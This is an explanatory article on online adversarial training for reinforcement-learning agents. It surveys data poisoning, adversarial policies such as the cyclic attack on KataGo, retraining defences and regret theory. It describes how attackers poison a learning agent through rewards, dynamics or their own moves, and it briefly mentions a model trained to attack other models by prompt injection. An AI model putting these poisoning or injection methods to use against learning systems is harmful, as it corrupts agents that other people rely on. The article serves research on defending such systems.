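# Online adversarial training in reinforcement learning and the risk of data poisoning

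## What are online adversarial training and data poisoning?

Online adversarial training is a proposed way of defending agents that learn by trial and error. The developers release an agent but leave its learning switched on, so that it trains on its encounters with real adversaries and, if all goes well, learns to resist attacks that have worked on it before. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone influences the data an agent learns from, so that the agent learns to behave worse or in a particular way that suits the attacker. Online adversarial training creates a risk of data poisoning because its data comes from people who have a reason to poison it.

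### Learning from games against strangers

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, or agent, improves by acting and receiving rewards. For example, an agent might play a board game on a public server against anyone who connects. At each turn it sees the position and makes a move. When the game ends, it receives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw. It isn't told which moves were good, so it has to work that out from the results of many games, most of them against players it knows nothing about.

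The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its action in each situation. In symbols, π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Training aims at a policy with a high expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to its policy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, give the standard identity that ties values together, the Bellman equation:

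V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the moves the policy may choose and the states that may follow. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent has to estimate these values, and each estimate depends on the estimates for later states, so an error in one can spread to the estimates for earlier states.

The agent learns from *experience*, a record of the situation, the action taken, the reward received and the next situation. Some of this experience has to come from *exploration*, which means trying actions without yet knowing how good they are, because an agent that only repeats its current favourites never finds out about the alternatives. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, describe the resulting loop, in which the agent plays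 with its current policy, updates the policy on the experience it has just gathered, and repeats. The agent's choices and its opponents' choices therefore both help to produce the training data during learning.

Theorists often judge a learner by its *regret*, the reward it lost compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) defines the regret after T steps as ρ\*T − (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}), where ρ\* is the highest average reward per step that any policy can achieve. A good learner's expected regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

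A game against strangers needs one more piece of notation, because two parties act. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, use the two-player Markov game:

M = (S, (A_α, A_ν), T, (R_α, R_ν))

S is the set of states. A_α is the set of actions available to the *adversary*, and A_ν is the set available to the *victim*, the agent that the adversary tries to make fail. T gives the probability of each next state after both have acted, and R_α and R_ν are their rewards. In a zero-sum game, such as most board games, one side's gain is the other's loss. The victim's next state and reward depend on what the adversary does, so the adversary is part of the victim's environment. The victim therefore learns about the game and about one unusual opponent from the same kind of data, the states and rewards it observes.

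### Attacks on behaviour and attacks on learning

A *test-time attack* makes a victim act badly without changing its policy, so the victim performs as well as before once the attacker leaves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an attacker against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attacker made only legal moves, and KataGo's weights stayed fixed throughout.

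Rakhsha and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, which changes the victim's policy itself, from test-time attacks, which perturb what the victim sees in order to change its decisions. Tampering with rewards is the clearest example of poisoning. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) classes it as a training-time attack because the reward function has no direct effect on a policy's performance once training is over. The score that the game server reports therefore affects how an agent plays only while the agent is still learning.

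Sun and colleagues distinguish untargeted attackers, who want the victim's total reward to be as low as possible, from targeted attackers, who try to bring the learned policy as close as possible to a chosen *target policy*. They consider untargeted attacks usually harder, because an attacker who does not know the environment must first discover the worst behaviour and then lead the victim to it. Some authors use "data poisoning" only for targeted attacks. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, defines it as manipulating an agent into learning a policy the adversary has chosen. The wider sense is more useful here, since an attacker who only wants to ruin the agent's performance can also do so by poisoning.

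Learning is usually divided into a training phase and a test phase, on the assumption that the agent stops learning before strangers can interact with it. If a deployed agent keeps learning, a single game can be both a test and training data. A stranger may win the game by exploiting a blind spot, and the record of that game may then push the agent's next update in a direction the stranger prefers.

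### What an adversary may be able to touch

Attackers differ in which part of the learning loop they can reach. Wu and colleagues list five targets: the environment, the agent's observations, its rewards, its actions and the policy itself. An attacker who can rewrite the policy directly has broken into the computer and has little need to poison the training. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a grouping that fits the game server better, because it includes attackers who only interact with the victim.

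An attacker with access to *observations* can falsify what the victim sees. In Sun and colleagues' example of a recommender system, the attacker could raise a teenager's recorded age so that the agent suggests unsuitable items. An attacker with access to *rewards* can falsify the score, for instance by faking a user's click or hiding a real one. An attacker may also change the victim's *executed actions* after the agent has chosen them, for instance by inserting a fake item into the recommender's list.

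An attacker with access to the environment's *dynamics* can change how one state leads to the next. Rakhsha and colleagues argue that this is sometimes more natural than changing rewards. For example, supply and demand drive the changes of state in inventory management, and a conversational agent's state is the history of the conversation. They also found this attack harder, because an attacker who can alter rewards freely can always make a chosen target policy optimal, while changing the dynamics sometimes cannot achieve this.

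The weakest form of access is control over only *one's own behaviour*. Gleave and colleagues point out that pedestrians and other drivers can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels. Similarly, a trader can send orders that show up in a rival's market data but cannot alter anyone else's orders. Gleave and colleagues use the term *adversarial policy* for behaviour chosen to make the victim fail. Poisoning can also work through this channel. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an attacker who controls a second agent while the victim trains beside it. For a game server, this form of access matters most because the operator can encrypt the score channel and guard the board display, but cannot stop strangers from choosing their own moves without closing the server to them.

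Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Wang and colleagues let the attacker run the victim's network on any input but not read its weights. Rakhsha and colleagues assume the attacker knows the environment's true rewards and dynamics, but not the learner's algorithm. That much knowledge of the environment is a generous assumption outside small problems. Sun and colleagues instead assume the attacker learns about the environment only by watching the victim's experience.

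Finally, attackers have limited means. Sun and colleagues cap both the number of training rounds an attacker may poison and the size of the change within a round. Theorists often express such limits as one number, the *corruption budget* C, the total amount of experience, or of change to it, that the adversary controls. On the game server, C might be the number of games an attacker can play, which depends on how easily the attacker can open new accounts.

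### Two meanings of "online"

In *offline adversarial training*, developers simulate or collect attacks and train an agent against them before releasing it or its next version. The released agent is a *frozen victim*, meaning that its policy no longer changes. In a large recent example from OpenAI, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model to attack other models, chiefly by prompt injection, which is planting text in a web page or file to hijack an agent that reads it. The attacker was rewarded for causing valid failures, while the defenders were rewarded for resisting attacks and still completing their tasks. OpenAI then used the attacker in training GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* also lists attacks from real use among the ordinary sources of training data for robustness. Training on these attacks is still offline in the sense used here if the developer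 collects them and trains the next version on them before releasing it.

*Online adversarial training*, by contrast, continues to train the deployed agent on its encounters with real adversaries. In much of the literature, however, "online" means only that learning happens while data are still arriving, whether or not the agent has been deployed. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both attacker and defender, entirely before release. Rakhsha and colleagues call a setting online when the adversary manipulates the feedback of an agent that is still learning, and offline when the agent computes the best policy for an environment it has been given. In *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019), which is about sequential learning in general, the victim learns from a stream of examples while the attacker watches its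 current model and adapts. The paper describes this as potentially more severe than poisoning a fixed dataset.

Results on poisoning nevertheless carry over fairly directly to deployed learners, since an agent that keeps learning after release is still in training. Results on defence carry over less well, because a stranger on a public server faces none of the restrictions placed on the attacker in GPT-Red's training. There, the developers chose the environments, rejected attacks that broke the rules, discarded the attacker's trial runs against the defender and computed the rewards for both sides. The attacker's reward depended on making the defender fail, never on what the defender would learn from failing.

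Developers normally control even the strength of the attacks used in training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that attacks that are too weak teach little robustness, while attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent with no useful signal to learn from. After deployment, the adversary sets the strength, so developers can no longer tune it.

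### The proposal and the argument around it

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the attack on KataGo, suggests that agents should learn from live attackers. The researchers tested three defences, two of them forms of offline adversarial training, and newly trained adversaries beat all three. In one sentence on future work, they mention "online or stateful defenses", which would update the victim alongside adversaries who are still trying to learn an exploit. They ran no experiment on this proposal.

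The work they cite for this suggestion, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), protects an image classifier by storing each user's recent queries. An attacker looking for a weak spot tends to send many near-copies of one image, so the system measures how close each new query is to the most similar earlier ones and cancels the account if they cluster too tightly. The classifier itself never changes, so the paper is a precedent only for the stateful half of the suggestion.

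In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) had already urged researchers to develop classifiers that continually change their decisions during deployment, calling any fixed model a "sitting duck". He offered a toy example rather than results, and he doubted that change alone would be enough.

Put together for reinforcement learning, the case for online adversarial training and the main objection to it form a four-step argument:

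1. Adversaries can exploit frozen agents. A policy that never changes lets an attacker search at leisure and then repeat whatever works. Goodfellow gives the arithmetic for a classifier that errs on 2% of inputs: an attacker finds a mistake after about 50 random tries on average, and by resubmitting it can push the error rate over 10,000 queries above 99%.

2. Learning from attacks could repair the weakness. If the agent on the game server trains on the games it loses, a winning trick should stop working after a while, and the attacker has to look for another one against an opponent that keeps moving.

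3. The attacker then influences the training data. *WAPP* (2026), a study of web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, states the problem in general form: "the training population becomes part of the attack surface". On the game server, anyone who can play can add to what the agent learns from.

4. The defence is therefore only as good as its resistance to poisoning. Developers have a reason for freezing agents in the first place. Gleave and colleagues note that in safety-critical systems it is standard practice to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. An operator who lets the agent go on learning gives up that assurance, and needs some other ground for believing that the policy after the next thousand games against strangers will be no worse than the one the developers tested.

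## Why is an agent that has stopped learning easy to exploit?

An attacker can practise indefinitely against an agent that has stopped learning, and a trick that works once will keep working. Researchers have found such tricks against agents that play simulated sports, Go and StarCraft II. They have also found that developers can usually patch a known attack easily, but that an attacker who trains again tends to find another.

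### The victim becomes part of the environment

Gleave and colleagues express the attacker's advantage as a simplification of the two-player game M. If the victim always draws its action from the same policy π_ν, the adversary can treat the victim's reply as one more thing the environment does. The game then becomes an ordinary problem for a single learner:

M_α = (S, A_α, T_α, R′_α)

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν)

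R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_ν, s′)

Here a_ν is sampled from π_ν(·|s). The states S and the adversary's actions A_α are unchanged. The victim no longer counts as a player, because its policy is now part of the transition function T_α and the reward function R′_α. The adversary only has to find the policy with the highest expected return in this new environment.

Even an attacker who knows all the rules can't write down T_α, because π_ν is unknown. The attacker therefore has to learn by trial and error, as standard reinforcement learning algorithms do. Gleave and colleagues allow the adversary unlimited tries. This is realistic for the game server, where a stranger can lose a game with very little consequence and the opponent is the same in game 1,001 as in game 1. An attacker who can download the agent can practice against it without the server.

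The simplification depends on π_ν staying fixed. If the victim's policy changed every week, T_α would change too, and the attacker's experience from last week would come from a slightly different environment.

A victim's *exploitability* measures how much an attacker could gain in this way. Wang and colleagues define it as the payoff of the best possible opponent minus the minimax value of the game, v, which is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly:

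exploitability(π_ν) = max over π_α of u_α(π_α, π_ν) − v

Here u_α is the adversary's expected payoff. Nobody can compute the maximum for a game as large as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states. Training an adversary gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. A failed attack does not prove that the victim is robust, because a better attacker might still succeed.

Developers freeze agents despite this so that the policy in use remains the one they validated. They could instead keep training the agent and repeat the validation before releasing each update, but that takes more work. They also worry that retraining will introduce new faults, and several of the retraining experiments below did make agents worse at their normal task.

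### A robot that wins without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that other researchers had trained to play simulated sports. These victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps through *self-play*, in which agents play against copies or earlier versions of themselves or their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. Gleave's team trained an adversarial blocker for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

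The adversary stays on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of its games, while a normal blocker won 47%.

To find out why the adversary won, the researchers hid its position from the runner. This "masked" runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, although it did worse than before against a normal blocker. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner observed rather than by physically blocking it. Unusual behavior alone wasn't enough, since opponents that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of these games. The attacker had to search for the particular postures that disrupted the runner's behavior.

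The attack worked better against some victims than others. In a sumo game, where a player that falls loses at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. It also did much worse against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the numbers they observe (24 for the humanoids and 15 for the four-legged robots). But the two kinds of robot also have different bodies, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

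Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a runner that trained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. A runner that trained against both kept most of that skill, and the normal blocker's win rate rose only from 48% to 57%.

The researchers then ran their attack again on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. But they won differently, by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining removed the runner's confusion, and that repeating the process might protect against a wider range of attacks.

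### KataGo and the ring of stones

The simulated athletes were not especially good at their sports, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. KataGo, which learned Go by self-play, was a harder test. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

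Wang and colleagues' adversary also searched ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to the strongest version of KataGo, it trained against older versions first and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary needed only 20.4 GPU-days of training (one GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It did this by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When they repeated the attack on the patched program, they found a more serious weakness.

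In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new *cyclic attack* exploits this rule. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the danger and estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. Often this estimate collapses only one move before the capture, too late to save the ring.

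More search made the attack less effective but didn't stop it. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary used 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later put the figure at 10%.

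This adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It wins only by exploiting a specific blind spot. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to exploit the same blind spot by studying its games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start.

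KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of games against ordinary strong players had not revealed them. An agent that learned only from such games would probably have kept the same weaknesses, so a deployed learner needs to face people who are trying to break it.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 with offline adversarial training. They started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and left the rest unchanged to preserve its ordinary strength. The original adversary won steadily fewer games, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. Its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo at 4,096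 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions, after the developers had raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent. One of their adversaries found an unrelated weakness, the *gift attack*, in which KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to recapture one but can't, because a rule forbids repeating earlier board positions. Another adversary, again cyclic, trained for several months against successive KataGo versions as they came out. Although KataGo kept changing, this adversary beat every version with that network design until the developers added positions from the adversary's games to the training data.

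The researchers also tested *iterated adversarial training*, in which the victim and adversary take turns training. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved victim. After nine rounds, the victim could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but a tenth adversary from the same line won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. The victim also became somewhat weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the version of KataGo it had started from when both used 4,096 visits.

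The third defence used a vision transformer, a type of neural network that takes in the whole board at once, because KataGo's usual network might be too focused on local patterns to recognise large rings. The vision transformer was also vulnerable, so the usual design could not be the sole cause.

The table gives the attackers' win rates against each victim. Compute shares include the cost of any earlier adversary from which the attacker started.

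| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 / 10 million | 97% / 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 / 100,000 | 47% / 17.5% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 13% |
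| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Continued cyclic | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | "Atari" cyclic | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last share is large because the researchers trained that victim only briefly. The "atari" adversary is the fairest test of the nine rounds, because it trained without access to any of the intermediate victims. It leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture ("in atari"). In one game described on the project's page, *Iterated adversarial training*, it spent over 100 moves closing in on KataGo's ring of stones before capturing it at move 223. The adversary won 81% of games against a victim playing at a superhuman level, using a trick that a human beginner could learn to avoid. Its win rate fell to 4% when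 the victim searched eight times as much, so the defence had some effect.

One of KataGo's developers offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the work. Rings are rare in self-play, so KataGo has little data on them, and it doesn't generalize enough from other fights between groups. Rings also have a vast number of variations, with different sizes and different groups inside or outside. An adversary learns to exploit the first one or two flaws that win games and has no incentive to find the rest. Training KataGo on the adversary's games therefore fixes those flaws but leaves many others.

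### Results from 2025 and 2026

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in StarCraft II, a video game of battles between armies. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained adversaries to control units that belong to neither army. The victim's win rate fell from 95% to zero when these units were present. Retraining the victim against them raised that win rate to 80%, but its win rate in normal battles, with no attacker, fell to 35%. The training had not settled when the researchers measured this, so a longer run, or one that mixed in normal battles, might have preserved more of the original skill.

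Peng and colleagues also tested PATROL, an existing defence designed for two-player games. The defended victim won 82% of its games under attack. When the researchers changed the number of adversaries and retrained them, its win rate fell to 38%. PATROL assumes a single known opponent, so the second test was partly outside the conditions it was designed for.

In Go, KataGo remains stronger than the best humans in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, according to a Korean newspaper report, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). However, Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to a Chinese newspaper's account of the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). That account credits Shin's win to careful play that protected his early lead and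 mentions no exploit.

A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said during a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". He said a player can make chaotic moves that lead the program on until its play collapses, and can win even after giving it nine stones. The Chinese news report of his remarks, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), gives no win rates or program versions. The remarks closely match what Wang and colleagues' expert had done three years earlier, so they are weak evidence about current programs. The latest network Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, when KataGo's developers began releasing a larger design. It is therefore still uncertain how well the newest networks resist a newly trained adversary.

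### Attacks cost more than patches

Defending against a fixed attack took little compute. In the iterated training, the victim needed 8 to 85 GPU-days to learn each defence. After the developers added positions from the new cyclic and gift attacks in February 2024, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits.

Finding the attacks took far more compute than learning to resist them. Over the nine rounds, training the victims used 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries used 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the victim trained for 8 GPU-days and the adversary for 1,195, although Tseng and colleagues think a better training schedule could have saved 420 of the adversary's GPU-days. The 5,114 GPU-days include 1,005 for the final adversary, which served only as a test, but leave out 2,223 for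 the original adversary that started the process. The ratio is above ten whether or not these are counted.

The compute shares in the table are small because they compare the attacks on KataGo with the full training of the networks they beat, which took more than 20,000 GPU-days each by Tseng and colleagues' estimate. The attacks still took more compute than patching an existing network. A developer who wants to patch hundreds of weaknesses must first find hundreds of attacks, and Tseng and colleagues describe this as the bottleneck in their defence. They suggest that a Go program might become fully robust by training on enough attacks, if researchers could generate them with less compute or the victim could learn more from each one.

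Online adversarial training would shift much of the work of finding exploits to the attackers. A stranger who wants to win rating points with a new trick has to play it on the server, where the operator can record every move. The operator then has a record of the trick without having to search for it, whether the stranger used a thousand GPU-days to find it or noticed it by luck. Something like this has already happened on a small scale with KataGo, when online players found new kinds of ring that beat it and its developers added those positions to its training.

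The saving may be smaller than 18 to 1, though, because the victims in the nine rounds trained on large numbers of games against each adversary, while a stranger might win only a handful before moving on. KataGo's developers avoided this problem by starting many self-play games from a single position, and a deployed learner would need a similar way to learn more from each attack. The developers also chose the positions themselves and used self-play to find the right replies. An agent that trained directly on its games against strangers would spare the developers the work of choosing positions, but it would be learning from moves that its attackers had chosen.

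## What can an agent gain by learning from real attacks?

An agent that learns from real attacks can stop making the mistakes that attackers exploit, as long as its rewards accurately reflect its losses. Researchers have found such gains in video games, simulated robots and a language model. In theory, a good learner is also guaranteed to eventually do about as well as the best fixed choice would have done against the moves its opponents actually made. This guarantee is limited because the opponents might have moved differently if the agent had made that choice.

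### How a loss changes the policy

An attacker learns from every attempt against a frozen victim, while "the defense learns nothing about the attacker", as *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting language-model agents, puts it. A learning agent can correct this imbalance by turning each lost game into a change of policy. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, does so by estimating a value for each action. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can from then on. After every step, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

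Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the agent on the game server can either extend a ring of stones, which it values at 0.9, or play a safer move, which it values at 0.6. It extends the ring, and a stranger captures the ring and wins. The reward is −1 and there is no next state, so with η = 0.1 the new estimate is 0.9 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.9) = 0.71. This is still above 0.6, so the agent still prefers to extend the ring. After a second such loss, the estimate falls to about 0.54 and the agent switches to the safer move, so the stranger's trick no longer works.

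In a real game, the mistake often comes many moves before the defeat. The defeat first lowers the agent's value estimate for the last position, and later updates carry that reduction back towards the move that caused the defeat. A neural network uses the same weights for all positions, so what the agent learns from one position changes its play in similar ones, whether or not it applies there.

The agent learns something useful from an attack only if the attacker can't change the reward, because the algorithm has no other evidence about which moves are good. If someone tampers with the server so that it records the lost game as a win, the same formula gives 0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.91, and the agent becomes more likely to walk into the trap again.

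### Atari agents that recovered under attack

Behzadan and Munir (2017) met this condition in an early experiment, reported in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*. They trained agents to play the Atari games Breakout and Pong from screen pixels. An attacker could alter the pixels before the agent saw them, but could not alter the score. The attacker knew the agent's network and changed each pixel by at most 0.4% of its range, in the direction most likely to make the agent choose a wrong action.

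The attacks began when the agents had almost finished learning, so the agents resembled deployed ones that were still learning. The attacker altered each observation with probability p. When p was 0.2 or 0.4, the agents' scores fell steadily and then recovered. When p was 0.8 or 1, the scores did not recover before the experiment ended.

The agents that recovered played almost as well as the original agent once the attacks stopped. When every observation was attacked at test time, they were also more robust than agents that had never trained under attack. The agents that failed to recover played badly even on clean screens.

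Behzadan and Munir explain the turning point through the agents' *replay memory*, a store of past experience from which the algorithm draws random batches for training. The algorithm can reuse each record many times, which helps an agent that sees only a few examples of an attack. At first the memory holds mostly clean records. The agent starts to adapt once the memory contains what the researchers call a "critical mass" of altered records, enough for the random batches to represent the attack.

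This explains why recovery takes time, but not why heavier attacks prevented it. If recovery required only enough altered records, the agent should have recovered soonest at p = 1.

In *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) analyzed how altered records bias the agent's value estimates. They found that the bias shrinks only if clean records outnumber altered ones, which requires the proportion of altered records, p, to be below 0.5. When they repeated their experiment on a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the agent again recovered at p = 0.2 and 0.4 but not at 0.8 or 1. Under the heavier attacks, the agent briefly did well while old clean records remained in its memory, but this effect faded after about 50,000 steps, when new records had replaced all the old ones. Neither experiment tested a value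 between 0.4 and 0.8, so the results fit a threshold of 0.7 as well as they fit 0.5.

An agent's training score can be accurate and still overstate how well the agent will play once an attack stops. In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) tested an attacker that altered the screen to reinforce whatever action the agent already favoured. They call the effect "an illusion of successful training", because the agent plays worse when the alterations stop. On clean screens, a standard agent trained under this attack scored 21.7 in the game Freeway, compared with 33.0 for one trained without it. In Road Runner it scored 7,067 instead of 9,407, although its results in Pong hardly changed. An operator therefore has to test a learning agent on games without the attacker as well as watch its scores.

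The same attack also gave the standard agent some protection. Under a test-time attack, it scored 22.5 in Freeway, while an agent trained without the attack scored zero. Fischer and colleagues got better results by using two networks. One learned the values in the usual way, while the other played the game and was trained on altered screens to copy the first network's choices. Their agent scored 32.5 in Freeway under the test-time attack, even after being attacked during training. They separated the networks because training the value network directly on altered screens can stop it from learning the game.

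### What a learner gains over a frozen player

Regret, the reward a learner lost compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, is one way to measure the gain from adapting. Suppose a frozen rock-paper-scissors player always plays rock, and an opponent has noticed and always plays paper. If a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, the frozen player scores −1,000 over 1,000 rounds. Always playing scissors would have scored 1,000, so the regret is 2,000, and it grows by 2 points with each further round.

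A *no-regret learner* is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A well-known example is the algorithm EXP3, which gives each action a weight and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. After each round, it divides the reward by the probability of the action it chose, to compensate for trying some actions less often. It then gives larger weights to actions with higher totals of these adjusted rewards.

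Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, give a bound on EXP3's expected average regret over T rounds:

2H√(K ln K / T)

K is the number of options and H is the range of the rewards. Rock-paper-scissors has K = 3 and H = 2, so the bound is about 0.23 points a round after 1,000 rounds and 0.023 after 100,000. Against the opponent who always plays paper, the learner should therefore average at least 0.77 points a round over the first 1,000 rounds, while the frozen player averages −1.

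The opponent will presumably notice and switch to rock. The guarantee still helps, because whatever the opponent plays, one of the three actions would win, one would draw and one would lose. Their payoffs add up to zero in every round, so at least one fixed action has a total of zero or more in hindsight. However the opponent adapts, a no-regret learner's expected average score can therefore fall below zero only by a margin that shrinks over time. A frozen player could get the same protection by choosing each action with equal probability, but it would average only zero against the opponent who always plays paper. In a game like Go, nobody knows the equivalent safe policy.

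### When the opponent reacts

Ordinary regret compares how well the learner did with how well a fixed action would have done against the same opponent moves. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that this comparison describes an impossible situation when the opponent adapts, because the opponent would still be reacting to the learner's original moves. The paper proposes *policy regret*, which accounts for how the opponent would have responded to the fixed action.

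Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, write the two measures side by side. Let u_t be the learner's reward in round t, which may depend on all its actions up to then:

Regret = E[max over a of Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, a) − Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_t)]

Policy regret = max over a of Σ u_t(a, …, a) − E[Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_t)]

The first formula replaces only the current move with the alternative action a and leaves the learner's actual history unchanged. In the second, the learner plays a from the start, so the opponent sees a different history.

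The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much the two can differ. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

A learner that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 1,004 over 1,000 rounds. The opponent, playing tit-for-tat, cooperated once and then defected 999 times. Always defecting was the best fixed choice against those moves, so the learner's ordinary regret is zero. A learner that always cooperated would have got 3 points a round, or 3,000, because the opponent would have cooperated too. The policy regret is therefore 1,996, almost 2 points a round.

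In *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (2003), De Farias and Megiddo used this case to argue that standard no-regret algorithms wrongly learn to defect. Defecting looks better in every round, and the algorithms don't account for the link between their own defections and the opponent's. Ordinary regret is also a poor measure of success. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026), Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues show that two tit-for-tat players have ordinary regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even though they cooperate throughout. With the points used here, each appears to lose 2 points a round by not defecting against a partner who always cooperated. The two players do well under the paper's own measure of regret, which lets both sides respond to the history of play.

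An operator who uses ordinary regret to judge a learning agent could make the same error. The operator would credit an update with the games it wins against an old attack, without counting a new attack that the update provoked. In a zero-sum game, the floor from rock-paper-scissors still applies, so attackers can't push a true no-regret learner far below the value of the game for long. But that floor doesn't show how much better the agent could have done if it had taken the attackers' reactions into account.

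Making policy regret small is harder. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no learner can do it against every adversary. Their proof uses an adversary that punishes the learner in every later round if the learner's first action is the wrong one. The learner can't know in advance which action is wrong, and it can't recover afterward. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because every action is equally bad in those later rounds.

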